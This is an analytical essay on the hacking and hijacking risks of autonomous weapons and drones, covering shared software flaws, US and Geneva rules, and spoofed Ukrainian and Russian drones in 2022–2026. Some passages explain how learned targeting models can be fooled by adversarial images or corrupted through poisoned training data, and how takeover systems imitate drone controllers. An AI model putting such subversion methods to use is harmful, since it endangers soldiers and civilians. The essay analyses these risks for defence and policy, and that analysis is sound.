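Klincewicz considers the reply that Arkin needs only simple if-then rules and better computer vision. He answers with one of Arkin's simulations, in which a drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The rules for what to do next are simple, but the simulation assumes that the drone has already recognised all these things and judged which matter. Klincewicz thinks those are the hard parts. Arkin himself listed accurate target recognition among the abilities he did not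 expect soon.

The premise is convincing for a robot that replaces infantry in a city, but much less so for one with a narrower job. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) judges that armies could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in limited situations, such as against military targets under the sea, where there are no civilians. Such a weapon needs far less judgement, but it also provides less of the benefit Arkin promised, because most war crimes happen where people live.

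Learned models change the premise more. Klincewicz leaves machine learning aside in a footnote and expects a huge program with separate search methods for settings such as a hostage situation or a forest. Today's language models can identify the problem with Dennett's wagon without a hand-written rule about bombs. The program that runs such a model can be fairly short, and most of the complexity lies in billions of numbers set by training. Klincewicz was therefore right to expect complexity, but counting lines of code now misses much of it.

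More complex software has more flaws. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has cut to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of these rates would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines, but Scharre considers its method too laborious for programs with millions of lines.

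Software proved correct is a small exception. At the error rates of the best-tested software, the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 kernel would contain between one and four errors, and the proofs rule out any that would break its specification. Nobody has proved anything comparable about a large learned model's judgement. Engineers can prove that the program running the model never writes to the wrong part of memory, but to prove that the model never mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, they would first need an exact definition of both in terms of camera pixels, which they don't have.

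A software flaw helps an attacker only if the attacker can reach it and gain something by using it. In the HACMS tests, the attackers had full control of the camera software and still could not get to the flight controls. A designer could likewise put the complex part of an autonomous weapon's software in a compartment of its own. But that part decides what to shoot, so an enemy who gets into it may not need to reach any other. A small program, mathematically proved correct, could sit between the targeting software and the gun and block firing outside a given area or after a given hour. This would limit the harm without preventing it, and the area limit would work only while the robot had its correct position, which false satellite signals could corrupt.

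A learned model weakens the premise in the enemy's favour, because tricks like the taped stop sign work without any programming mistake. In an experiment Scharre describes, image-recognition networks whose code was working normally identified static and wavy lines as animals and objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

Klincewicz considers several ways of reducing the risk, including adding firewalls and better safety procedures, or holding the weapons back until security research has overtaken them. He finds both too optimistic because he thinks the basics of computer security show that attackers can break into any system. The EFF (2018), a digital rights group, also warned that military AI would have to run on insecure platforms until computer security improved. The HACMS results are the best evidence against a claim as strong as Klincewicz's. His historical evidence is also weaker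 than he suggests. He writes that militants in Iraq "regularly hacked" Predators, but they had only received an unencrypted broadcast. His other example is the RQ-170, whose loss nobody has explained.

He takes Roberts's solution, isolation, more seriously. He concedes that cutting all communication would make a weapon "difficult if not impossible to hijack", which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that such weapons, if deployed, "will be hacked and hijacked". He objects that an isolated weapon would be useful only on predictable battlefields, such as open desert or water, and that nobody would clearly be responsible if it killed innocent people. Those may be good reasons not to build one, but they are not about hacking. He makes a better point about security in a footnote, where he notes that the weapon would probably still need satellite navigation.

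**The harm outweighs the gain.** Klincewicz admits in another footnote that he takes this for granted. The comparison needs three figures: the harm that obedient robots prevent each year (*b*), the chance each year that an enemy hijacks the fleet (*q*) and the harm a hijacking would do (*H*). His premise holds if

*q* × *H* > *b*

For example, if the robots prevented 50 unlawful deaths a year and a hijacking would kill 1,000 people, the premise would hold only if the chance of a hijacking were above 5 percent a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable estimates.

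The result also depends on what the autonomous robot replaces. Klincewicz compares it with a human soldier, who can't be hacked. In many armies the real alternative is a drone that a soldier controls over a radio link, and that drone has complex software too. An autonomous robot could be riskier or safer than that drone. Klincewicz's argument seriously weakens the idea that robot soldiers would make war cleaner, but it doesn't show that autonomy makes a drone easier to hijack than remote control does.

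### One flaw in a thousand robots

Scharre is more concerned with how much harm a failure does before somebody stops it than with how likely it is. This harm, which he calls the damage potential, grows with the weapon's power, speed, range and ammunition, and with the time people need to step in. He compares two weapons that home in on radar transmitters. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that destroys itself in the attack, can search for more than two and a half hours and choose a radar on its own. If a fault made both weapons classify friendly radars as hostile, the Harpy would have over thirty times as long to find one. An autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking its own side until it ran out of missiles.

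Defense One (2015) drew a similar contrast for hacking. A software flaw might let an enemy ground a modern fighter aircraft, but it might let them control an autonomous weapon.

Differences between people help limit such damage, because thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make the same mistake at the same moment, but thousands of robots with the same software can. Scharre calls the worst result "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. He gives a real example of a shared flaw that caused failures without any enemy action. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line on their way across the Pacific, the computers failed in all of them.

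This matters even when the average risk is low. Suppose an army has 1,000 robots, and each has a 1 percent chance of falling under enemy control during a war. The army should expect to lose 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 robots. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, or usual spread around that average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, and the chance of losing more than 30 is roughly one in 16 million.

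Now suppose all the robots share one flaw, and there is a 1 percent chance that the enemy finds it and can use it on all of them. The average loss is still 10, but the army will lose either none of its robots or all 1,000.

| Fleet of 1,000 robots | Average loss | Chance of losing none | Chance of losing 100 or more | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot at risk independently | 10 | 0.004% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
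| Ten designs of 100 robots, each with its own flaw | 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| One design with one shared flaw | 10 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

The fleet with one design will usually look the safest, because in 99 wars out of 100 nothing happens to it. An army would therefore learn almost nothing about the danger from its past losses.

Using ten designs practically removes the chance of total loss, but makes the loss of at least 100 robots almost ten times as likely. Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether the army could survive losing 100. Vignard points out that different systems limit shared weaknesses, but common standards help machines work together. Ten designs also take more work to write and check, so each may get less attention and have more flaws. They may not be independent if they use the same chips, software libraries or keys.

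The example leaves out two things that matter in a war. Accidents happen at random, but an enemy who has found a flaw can wait to exploit it until the day of an offensive. However, the enemy must also reach the robots that have the flaw, which is harder when they are isolated. An enemy might send one command to a thousand connected robots in seconds, but would have to tamper with the software of isolated robots before they set out or put something in front of each one's sensors.

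An enemy might put a whole fleet out of use for a while by taking over one robot. Vignard suggests that if a single weapon attacked its own side, the army might ground every weapon of that class while it found out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an attack.

### Subversion from the design office to the battlefield

Much of this argument concerns finished weapons, but an enemy can start during development. *Subverting Skynet* (Maschmeyer, 2022) describes three ways to make an autonomous weapon fail its owner or turn on them. An enemy could tamper with the algorithm during design, corrupt the training data, or alter the physical objects the weapon has learned to respond to. The first two would happen before the robot left the factory, so cutting its radio link would not prevent them. They would also almost automatically create a shared flaw, because every robot of the type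 gets the same software and training.

In 2022, the security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer found no technical fix available and proposed two strategic ones. Counterintelligence could catch people trying to get at the design or the data, just as watching John Walker more closely might have protected the US Navy's encryption keys. An army could also keep enough human forces to defeat its own robots if they were turned against it. Both measures would reduce the benefits of using robots, especially the second, because an army that must always be able to beat its robots cannot use them to replace many soldiers. Maschmeyer concluded that, for now, the difficulties of deploying such weapons outweighed the opportunities.

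Attackers face difficulties too. In an earlier article on cyber operations against Ukraine, *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer argued that they have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. Operations prepared quickly tend to have weaker effects, and those with strong effects are more likely to be discovered or go wrong. An enemy who wanted to corrupt a robot's training data, for example, would have to plant the bad data long before the war, could not easily test the result, and might find that engineers had since retrained the model. It is therefore much harder to make a fleet change sides on command than to make it work badly.

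Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, write that until recently hardly anyone had seriously considered that someone might deliberately exploit AI weaknesses in autonomous weapons. That is probably true of the wider debate, which was mostly about law and ethics, but Scharre and Vignard had both described the danger several years earlier.

### What the American rules require

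The United States addressed this risk in its rules before most of this literature was published. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09, required designers to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". It also required anti-tamper mechanisms, which make equipment harder to open, copy or alter, or erase its secrets if someone tampers with it. The directive left the choice of mechanism to other rules and to the designers. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stresses that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or demand a "human in the loop". Senior officials had to approve weapons outside certain exempt categories before development and again before use.

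Klincewicz argues that a weapon reliable enough to avoid unintended attacks would need complex software, which would be hard to secure. This is a real problem for a robot soldier, but a simpler weapon with a narrower task can be both more reliable and more secure.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier text, refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system" instead of "loss of control". The new wording covers misdirection and jamming as well as takeover, which the old phrase fits best. The new version requires repeated cyber tests, and weapons with AI have to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Before a weapon enters service, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This partly meets Vignard's concern about repairs, though a weapon out of contact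 would have to return first. Another addition requires that the relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technology, which Scharre, in notes published by CNAS (2023), links to the spread of neural networks since 2012.

The 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the 2023 text requires only "sufficient confidence" that they will. The Arms Control Association, which counts six uses of that phrase in the new text and none in the old, thinks the revision can be read both as stiffer requirements and as a road map for getting weapons approved. The newer wording is more realistic, since no test can ensure that an enemy will find no weakness.

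The 2023 text also dropped a rule about lost radio contact. The 2012 text barred uncrewed aircraft and vehicles with semi-autonomous weapons from picking new targets when their communications failed, so that jamming could not turn them into autonomous weapons. Dropping the rule may make little practical difference, because a drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed counts as having an autonomous mode and normally needs the senior officials' approval. But the pressure on those officials to approve such drones grows as jamming gets worse.

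Both versions of the directive exclude unarmed machines, so neither would have applied to a surveillance drone like the RQ-170, even if it carried secrets. Other Pentagon rules on cybersecurity may still apply. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's effect also depends on testing, and many weapon programmes put off their cybersecurity assessments, according to GAO's 2026 figures. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (July 2026) called for an update to the definitions because people still could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

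### The talks in Geneva

International rules are much vaguer. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Vignard reports that in 2016 they agreed to look further at the risks of cyber operations against autonomous weapons. According to Vignard, a discussion paper for the 2017 talks raised the question of whether anyone could make autonomous machines foolproof against hacking, and industry experts answered with a clear no.

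In November 2019 the governments adopted guiding principles. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists will obtain the weapons. The principles are not binding, and a government can comply with this one by considering the risks and then doing nothing. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, explains that binding rules are hard to agree on because they need new diplomatic language and because governments do not want to give up the military value of autonomy. He still thinks regulation is essential, because he judges the strategic and ethical risks to be greater than the military benefits.

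In 2023 the governments assigned a group of experts to formulate elements of an international instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The United States has preferred nonbinding commitments, and Russia has resisted new binding rules. A binding instrument could require specific protections against hacking, whereas the 2019 principle is only that governments should consider the risk.

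## Drones steered off course or taken over in flight since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have launched long-range drones by the hundred and made heavy use of jamming and false satellite signals, which now routinely send drones off course. Takeovers, in which a drone obeys the enemy's commands, are much harder to document.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

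In 2026, armed Ukrainian drones repeatedly entered the airspace of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members that support Ukraine. The drones were flying north, close to the Latvian and Estonian borders, to attack Russia's Baltic ports. According to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026), these ports handle nearly 40 percent of Russian oil and gas exports.

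A drone crashed in Estonia in August 2025. The head of the Estonian security service thought it was a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming had diverted, according to The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025). A longer series of incidents began in late March 2026. Meduza's *Last week Ukrainian drones reportedly landed in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania* (2026) describes drones entering Latvia and Estonia from Russia, one of which hit a power plant's smokestack. Several more crashed in Finland, and Kyiv apologised after the Finns confirmed that at least one was Ukrainian (Kyiv Independent, 2026).

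On 7 May drones hit an oil depot at Rēzekne in Latvia, 40 kilometres from the Russian border, damaging four empty tanks and injuring nobody. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports two drones. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* reports three: one exploded at the depot, one crashed in a field and one flew back out of Latvia. Ukraine confirmed the drones were its own. The Latvian defence minister resigned over the country's weak air defences, and the prime minister lost office soon afterwards.

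On 19 May a drone crossed from Russia into south-eastern Estonia at about noon. A Romanian F-16 on a training flight shot it down with a single missile at 12:14, DW reported. NATO told Reuters that this was the first missile its Baltic air mission had ever fired in defence of the alliance. The next day another drone approached Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, and the authorities sent people to shelters, closed the airport and cleared parliament. It was the city's first such alert since 2022, according to *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026).

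The incursions continued that summer, when NATO shot down a drone over Latvia, which blamed Russian electronic warfare, according to CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot*. On the night of 11 November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states, and one of the drone warnings issued that night covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people, as Sytas and Golubkova reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026). Fighter jets twice tried and failed to shoot one down over Lithuania, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

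Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), published on 2 December, gives the latest count from Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem. Drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, mostly for only minutes, and six had fallen in Estonia. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against nearby parts of Russia over the same months, so at most about 2 percent of them entered Estonia.

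### Steered, or only lost?

Figures from Lithuania made deliberate steering sound likely. On 26 May Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of its communications regulator, said that Russia now had 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. He put their reach at 450 kilometres. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) notes that he did not explain how this was measured, and that Moscow has frequently denied such accusations.

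The growth in the number of interference sources is credible, but most of it came before the rise in drone incursions. *Europe must strengthen the resilience of its satellite navigation system*, by Lithuania's Ministry of Transport and Communications, cites the same regulator's data showing at least five sources of interference in Kaliningrad in March 2025 and 31 by October. The incursions multiplied only in March 2026, when Ukraine was stepping up its attacks on the ports.

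The 450 kilometres also need care, because satellite-navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth gets in the way. A standard approximation for the greatest distance at which a transmitter can reach a receiver is

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. For a transmitter 50 metres up and an airliner at 10,000 metres, d is about 440 kilometres, close to the Lithuanian figure. For a drone at 100 metres it is only about 70. Marek Kohv, an Estonian security expert who has seen wreckage from the incursions, says in BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), a summary of BBC reporting, that the drones were mostly of a type that flies low and slowly. Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad, so ground antennas there probably couldn't have misled a low-flying drone on its way to the depot.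 Russia would have needed a transmitter closer to the route. It has plenty of mobile ones, but they aren't in the Lithuanian count.

Jamming alone could account for many of the incursions. A jammed drone has to navigate by its own instruments, which drift. If its heading is wrong by five degrees, it will be about 40 kilometres off course after flying 450 kilometres. An uncorrected crosswind of 20 kilometres an hour would push it equally far in two hours. Either would be enough to take a drone from the border to Rēzekne.

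A false position can also send drones into NATO countries even if nobody chose that destination. Experts cited in BB.LV's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026) describe a drone that receives a false position deeper inside Russia than its real one and turns west to get back to its route. A transmitter that protects a port by giving every passing drone the same false position could repeatedly divert drones this way.

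Ukraine says that Russia is diverting its drones on purpose. According to Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026), Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said on 31 March that Ukraine had intelligence showing this, and after the depot strike he said that investigations had proved it. Höller considers that statement the strongest public confirmation so far. But on 27 May, more than two weeks later, a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that an inquiry was still trying to determine how Russia was diverting the drones. Ukraine also has an interest in the answer, because a senior Swedish military source said that Ukraine was deliberately flying drones close to the border, where Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Kyiv denies this.

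Kohv doubts that Russia is steering the drones. He thinks it mainly jams satellite navigation, and points out that some drones came down in random places. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also treats the incursions as a result of Russia's defensive measures. Kuliesius himself said that interference near Kaliningrad rises during Ukrainian drone attacks, as one would expect if it were meant for air defence. Todd Humphreys, who led the White Sands test, judged in September 2025, however, that interference from places so far from the front was more likely to be offensive, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025). But he was talking about disruption to European flights in general, six months before the series of drone incursions began.

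Drift alone makes it hard to explain how a drone reached the oil depot. Oil tanks cover a tiny part of eastern Latvia, so a lost drone would probably have come down in a field or a forest. Just Security suggests that jamming may have pushed the drones across the border, and that their onboard recognition software may then have mistaken a Latvian oil depot for a Russian one. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports a similar suggestion from Latvia. If that is right, nobody on either side chose the target. An accurately calculated false position could also have brought a drone there, but whoever sent it would have needed to know the drone's programmed route.

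A small heading error would not explain why a drone, presumably Ukrainian, appeared in Lithuania's Varėna district in March, about 350 kilometres from the nearest part of Russia's Pskov region. Nobody has explained the flight of 11 November either, in which a drone crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia. Herem lists mistakes in programming the routes, as well as Russian interference, among the possible causes of the Estonian incursions.

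Russian interference probably caused many of the drone incursions into NATO countries. Russia may have deliberately steered drones there, but no government has published the signal recordings or flight data that would show it. Just Security argues that Russia violated Baltic airspace whether or not it meant to, but that an illegal use of force has to be directed against the state concerned. It adds that knowingly disregarding the danger could still count as an illegal use of force.

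### Russian drones that went astray

Ukraine does the same to Russia's Shahed-type drones, propeller-driven attack drones of Iranian design. The Ukrainian air force's reports are the best source of numbers, because they used to list separately the drones that vanished from radar without being shot down. For the night of 25 to 26 November 2024, the air force counted 188 Russian drones. It said it had shot down 76 and lost track of about 95, probably because of electronic warfare, and that five more had flown towards Belarus.

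Half the drones disappeared, but fewer than 3 percent were seen leaving for another country. The 95 probably include cheap decoys that flew until their fuel ran out, and may include drones that were jammed or broke down, so the figure is not a count of spoofed drones. The figures also come from the side that wants credit for its defences. Russia evidently took the threat seriously, since it fitted its drones with Kometa antennas, which reduce reception from the direction of an interfering transmitter, and kept adding elements to them.

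In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course, while Poland insisted the incursion was deliberate. As in the Baltic case, the drones could have crossed the border for either reason.

### How a takeover system works

A takeover system imitates the drone's own controller. It picks up the radio signal between the drone and its pilot, compares the signal with a library of known types, and transmits commands in the same format. If the drone accepts them, the system can make it land or return home. The Israeli company D-Fend Solutions is among those selling such equipment. It appeals to police and airports because a drone that lands on command is less dangerous than one that falls out of the sky.

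These systems work best against shop-bought drones, because many of those drones share a few manufacturers' radio formats. Home-built drones can also be vulnerable. In 2022 the security company NCC Group reported flaws in ExpressLRS, an open-source radio link popular for small drones, that could let an attacker take over the controls. Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine use this link or a derivative of it.

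A takeover system fails if the drone only accepts commands authenticated with a key that the attacker lacks, or if the drone's radio format isn't in the system's library. It also fails if the drone doesn't receive commands in flight. According to BB.LV, many long-range drones fly a programmed route without contact with an operator, which leaves nothing to intercept. The drones that strayed into the Baltic states were probably mostly of this kind, so Russia could have sent them off course but not taken control of them.

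There is little good evidence of takeovers in war. Soldiers and manufacturers have described takeovers of small drones in Ukraine, but a video of a drone landing among enemy troops doesn't show whether those troops took command of it, jammed it or waited for its battery to run down. The best-known official claim dates from January 2018, when thirteen armed, home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia's defence ministry said its forces had shot down seven and taken control of six. Three of the six landed and three exploded when they hit the ground. The ministry also said the drones were flying to programmed satellite coordinates, so "control" may have meant jamming or spoofing, especially as half of the six blew up.

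### Has anyone turned a seized robot on its owners?

No. As of December 2026 there is no publicly confirmed case of an enemy seizing an armed robot in flight and using it to strike the side that launched it. The reported cases that come closest are these, with the best-supported first:

| Case | Well supported | Unproven | Strike on the side that launched it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian oil depot, May 2026 | Armed Ukrainian drones hit it, and Ukraine confirmed they were its own | That Russia steered them there | No, on a country friendly to that side |
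| Drones over Estonia, 2026 | 39 entries and six fallen drones, by the government's count | What sent most of them off course | No |
| Russian drones heading for Belarus, November 2024 | Five in one night, by the Ukrainian air force's count | Whether spoofing, jamming or a fault was responsible | None reported |
| Attack on Russian bases in Syria, 2018 | The attack took place | That Russia gave the drones commands | No |
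| Small drones in Ukraine | Takeover is technically possible | Most individual accounts | None confirmed |

Such a strike would be rare, partly because making the drone crash is quicker and removes the same danger. To carry out the strike, the attacker has to send valid commands and see where the drone is going, which usually means reading its video. There also has to be a target within range, and a small attack drone with five minutes of battery left, flying at 60 kilometres an hour, can cover only 5 kilometres.

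A hijacked drone may still have killed soldiers of its own army without the public learning of it. The army might have taken the strike for a malfunction or preferred not to discuss it, and the hijackers would have wanted to protect their method, as the British protected their Room 40 codebreaking in the First World War. But hundreds of thousands of small drones have flown in the war in Ukraine, where many cameras are recording, so if such strikes were common, good evidence of one would probably have appeared by now.

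### What the protections cost

A fibre-optic cable is the most complete protection for a short-range drone. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre that carries its commands and video, so an enemy has no radio signal to detect, jam or imitate. Russian forces began using these drones widely in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed. The spool reduces the weight of explosives or batteries a drone can carry, and the fibre can snag or break. An enemy who finds the fibre may be able to follow it back towards the operator. The fibre's length also limits the drone's range, often to between 10 and 20 kilometres, which rules out long-range attacks.

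Radio-controlled drones can keep changing frequency, so that a jammer on one channel interrupts them only briefly. The controller and the drone have to change in step, which makes the radio more complicated. An enemy can respond by jamming a wide range of frequencies at once, but this needs more power and, as BB.LV notes, would first disrupt the enemy's own communications. Changing the control frequency doesn't protect the satellite receiver, which has to use the frequencies on which the satellites transmit.

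A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored pictures. False satellite signals can't affect this directly, but darkness, fog, fresh snow and open water can make the ground unrecognisable. Anyone who recovers the drone can also learn its route from the stored pictures. A cheaper defence is to check satellite coordinates against the drone's inertial instruments. According to BB.LV, a drone whose instruments placed it near Pskov would reject satellite coordinates for Tver. False coordinates that drift gradually from the true position could still pass this check.

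Autonomy in the last stretch of flight protects a drone from jamming, which is usually strongest close to the target. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it even after the link fails, but nobody can then call the attack off. The risk is fairly small if a person has just chosen the vehicle. It is much larger if a long-range drone looks for its own target after hours of jamming, because it may attack something in the wrong country even if its software works correctly. This may have happened at the depot at Rēzekne.

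These incidents also burden Ukraine's allies. Estonian officials have told Kyiv that they expect it to control its drones better, and several Baltic officials and public figures warned the Kyiv Independent that further incidents could weaken support for Ukraine. Herem said Estonia would need more than 1,000 people to keep its existing means of destroying drones ready day and night in peacetime.

### Telling whose drone is coming

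A defender has to decide whose drone it is before shooting at it, but in the Baltic states this has often been possible only from the wreckage. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. On 27 November 2026, Latvia sent up an interceptor drone against an intruder, but it returned without identifying where the intruder was from (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026). Serial numbers on the parts can help identify a crashed drone. They are also a reason to doubt a theory, mentioned by BB.LV, that Russia repairs fallen Ukrainian drones and launches them at the Baltic states.

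Hostile drones are harder to identify at a base that flies its own, because troops there expect some approaching aircraft to be friendly. On 28 January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited two unnamed officials who said that troops might have confused it with an American drone returning at the same time. About a week later, the military's initial assessment suggested instead that the drone had flown too low for anyone to detect it (Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*).

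The Army's full investigation supported neither version completely. The Army had withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained. At 5:30 a.m. the night crew was watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later an unknown object appeared on radar, approaching from the south, but the crew and the base's surveillance camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the object or told people to take cover before the explosion at 5:35.

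The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft" rather than a decision that it was friendly. The crew said they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. Some said the American drone's landing might have distracted them, and the militia may have timed the attack for that moment, exploiting the American drone without interfering with it.

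The crew were also exhausted, unsure who could give orders, and working with radars that could not tell a drone from other objects. Four months earlier, a higher command had refused the base a system for shooting drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. The base had only electronic defences, designed to disable drones or disrupt their path. Afterwards the Army shortened the night shift from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and increased training.

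Electronic identification can make it easier for a base to tell whether an aircraft is friendly. The base sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft uses a key to send the correct reply. Fitting this to every small drone adds expense and weight, and puts another key where an enemy might capture it. Also, if an enemy took over a drone in flight, the drone would still carry its owner's key and could go on identifying itself as friendly.

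## What captured drones have given away since 2022

An enemy who cannot take over a drone in flight may still capture it after it comes down. Jamming, gunfire, faults and flat batteries bring down drones in Ukraine every day, and both armies collect them.

A recovered drone may contain a flight log, which records its position at each moment, starting at the launch site. Many drones also store their home position. Recorded video shows what the operators were looking for, and its first and last seconds may show where they work. The radio holds its frequency settings and perhaps its encryption keys, and the circuit boards carry makers' names and serial numbers. Investigators can compare all this with other evidence. *Drone Forensics*, published by JAPCC, a military research centre that works with NATO, mentions that mobile phone mast records can support an operator's location extracted from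 the drone.

### Finding the crews

A launch site is worth finding because a trained crew is harder to replace than a cheap drone. In September 2026 a Russian soldier with the call sign Groza said that his unit collects fallen Ukrainian drones and hands over their "brains" for study because they may still hold records of the launch. Петров (2026) reported this for the Russian state broadcaster in *Военный "Востока": проверяем наличие записей о точках ВСУ в "мозгах" БПЛА*. Groza's remark is evidence that Russia looks for these records, but he mentioned no resulting strike, so it does not show whether the search succeeds.

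In the strikes that Russia has described in more detail, it found the targets by watching drones land. In July 2026 its defence ministry said that a reconnaissance drone had filmed two Ukrainian soldiers in the town of Oleksiievo-Druzhkivka, each coming out of a building to pick up a small Mavic drone. Artillery and attack drones later destroyed both drone control points, according to *В Минобороны рассказали, как ВСУ выдали пункты управления БПЛА в ДНР* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета.

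*Российский дрон зацепился за украинский и выявил пункт управления ВСУ* (Кондратьева, 2026) reports a stranger account from November, which it attributes to the Russian defence ministry. According to the ministry, a Russian pilot with the call sign Sega flew a small explosive drone into an R-18, a heavy Ukrainian drone with several rotors, but the explosive did not go off and the two drones became entangled. Sega switched off his drone's motors and watched through its camera as the R-18 carried it to the place where it landed. He directed two other Russian drones there, and when a Ukrainian technician walked up to the R-18, they attacked, killing him and destroying it. The headline refers to a Ukrainian control point, but the ministry's account describes only a landing place and one technician.

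Both stories come from one side of the war. They are plausible, since neither requires unusual technology, but the ministry has good reason to publicise only the times the trick worked. If the stories are accurate, encryption would not have helped the Ukrainians, because the drones revealed their home positions by flying there. Crews can reduce this danger by landing drones some distance away and collecting them later, but this means fewer flights in a night.

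### Radios, maps and targets

Ukraine has learned from wreckage how Russian drones keep in contact with their operators. In 2023 a downed Shahed contained a SIM card from Kyivstar, a Ukrainian phone company. Military analysts suggested that Russia was using Kyivstar's network to track the drone and change its route. According to Meduza's *SIM card from Ukrainian telecom operator found inside downed Russian drone* (2023), Kyivstar started working with the police to prevent a repeat. A phone company can block a suspicious card, which does much less harm than jamming the network that everyone nearby relies on.

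Later drones carried equipment to form their own network. On 16 September 2025, Ukrainians recovered an undamaged Geran-3, a jet-powered Russian attack drone, from a cornfield, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine recovers Russia’s undamaged Geran-3 jet kamikaze drone*. It had a camera and a modem for a mesh network, in which drones relay signals to one another. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Captures Intact Russian Shahed-3 Drone*, about a similar find, explains that this lets an operator control a drone far beyond direct radio range. Experts told The Independent that the radio link on another recovered drone would allow an operator in Russia to give it a new target in flight. Earlier Shaheds could not change course after launch.

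A defender who recovers a drone's modem can find out which frequencies it can use and concentrate jamming on them. The satellite navigation antenna indicates how many jammers the defender might need. In principle, an antenna with *n* elements can cancel interference from *n* − 1 directions, so seven jammers may not be enough against a drone with eight elements. Ukraine has published what it found in these drones, but not how it changed its jamming as a result.

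Some of the Russian Molniya drones that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026 had no antenna for an operator. On 6 July one of them exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials say it flew a programmed course to the area and then chose its own target. Its computer was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it used to navigate. They also said its code showed what kinds of object it was trained to attack, reportedly including propane tanks. Jamming the control link would be useless against such drones, but covering or moving the tanks might help.

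Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation whose reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the computer in each. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the investigation, and the description of the data comes from the Ukrainian side.

### Tracing the suppliers

The computers in the photographs were Nvidia Jetson Orins, civilian modules that cost a few hundred dollars. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed this. The company denied selling them in Russia but said that resellers offer them widely and that it cannot track each one. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service, had found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile. Its markings showed a production date of March 2025, long after Western countries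 restricted such exports to Russia.

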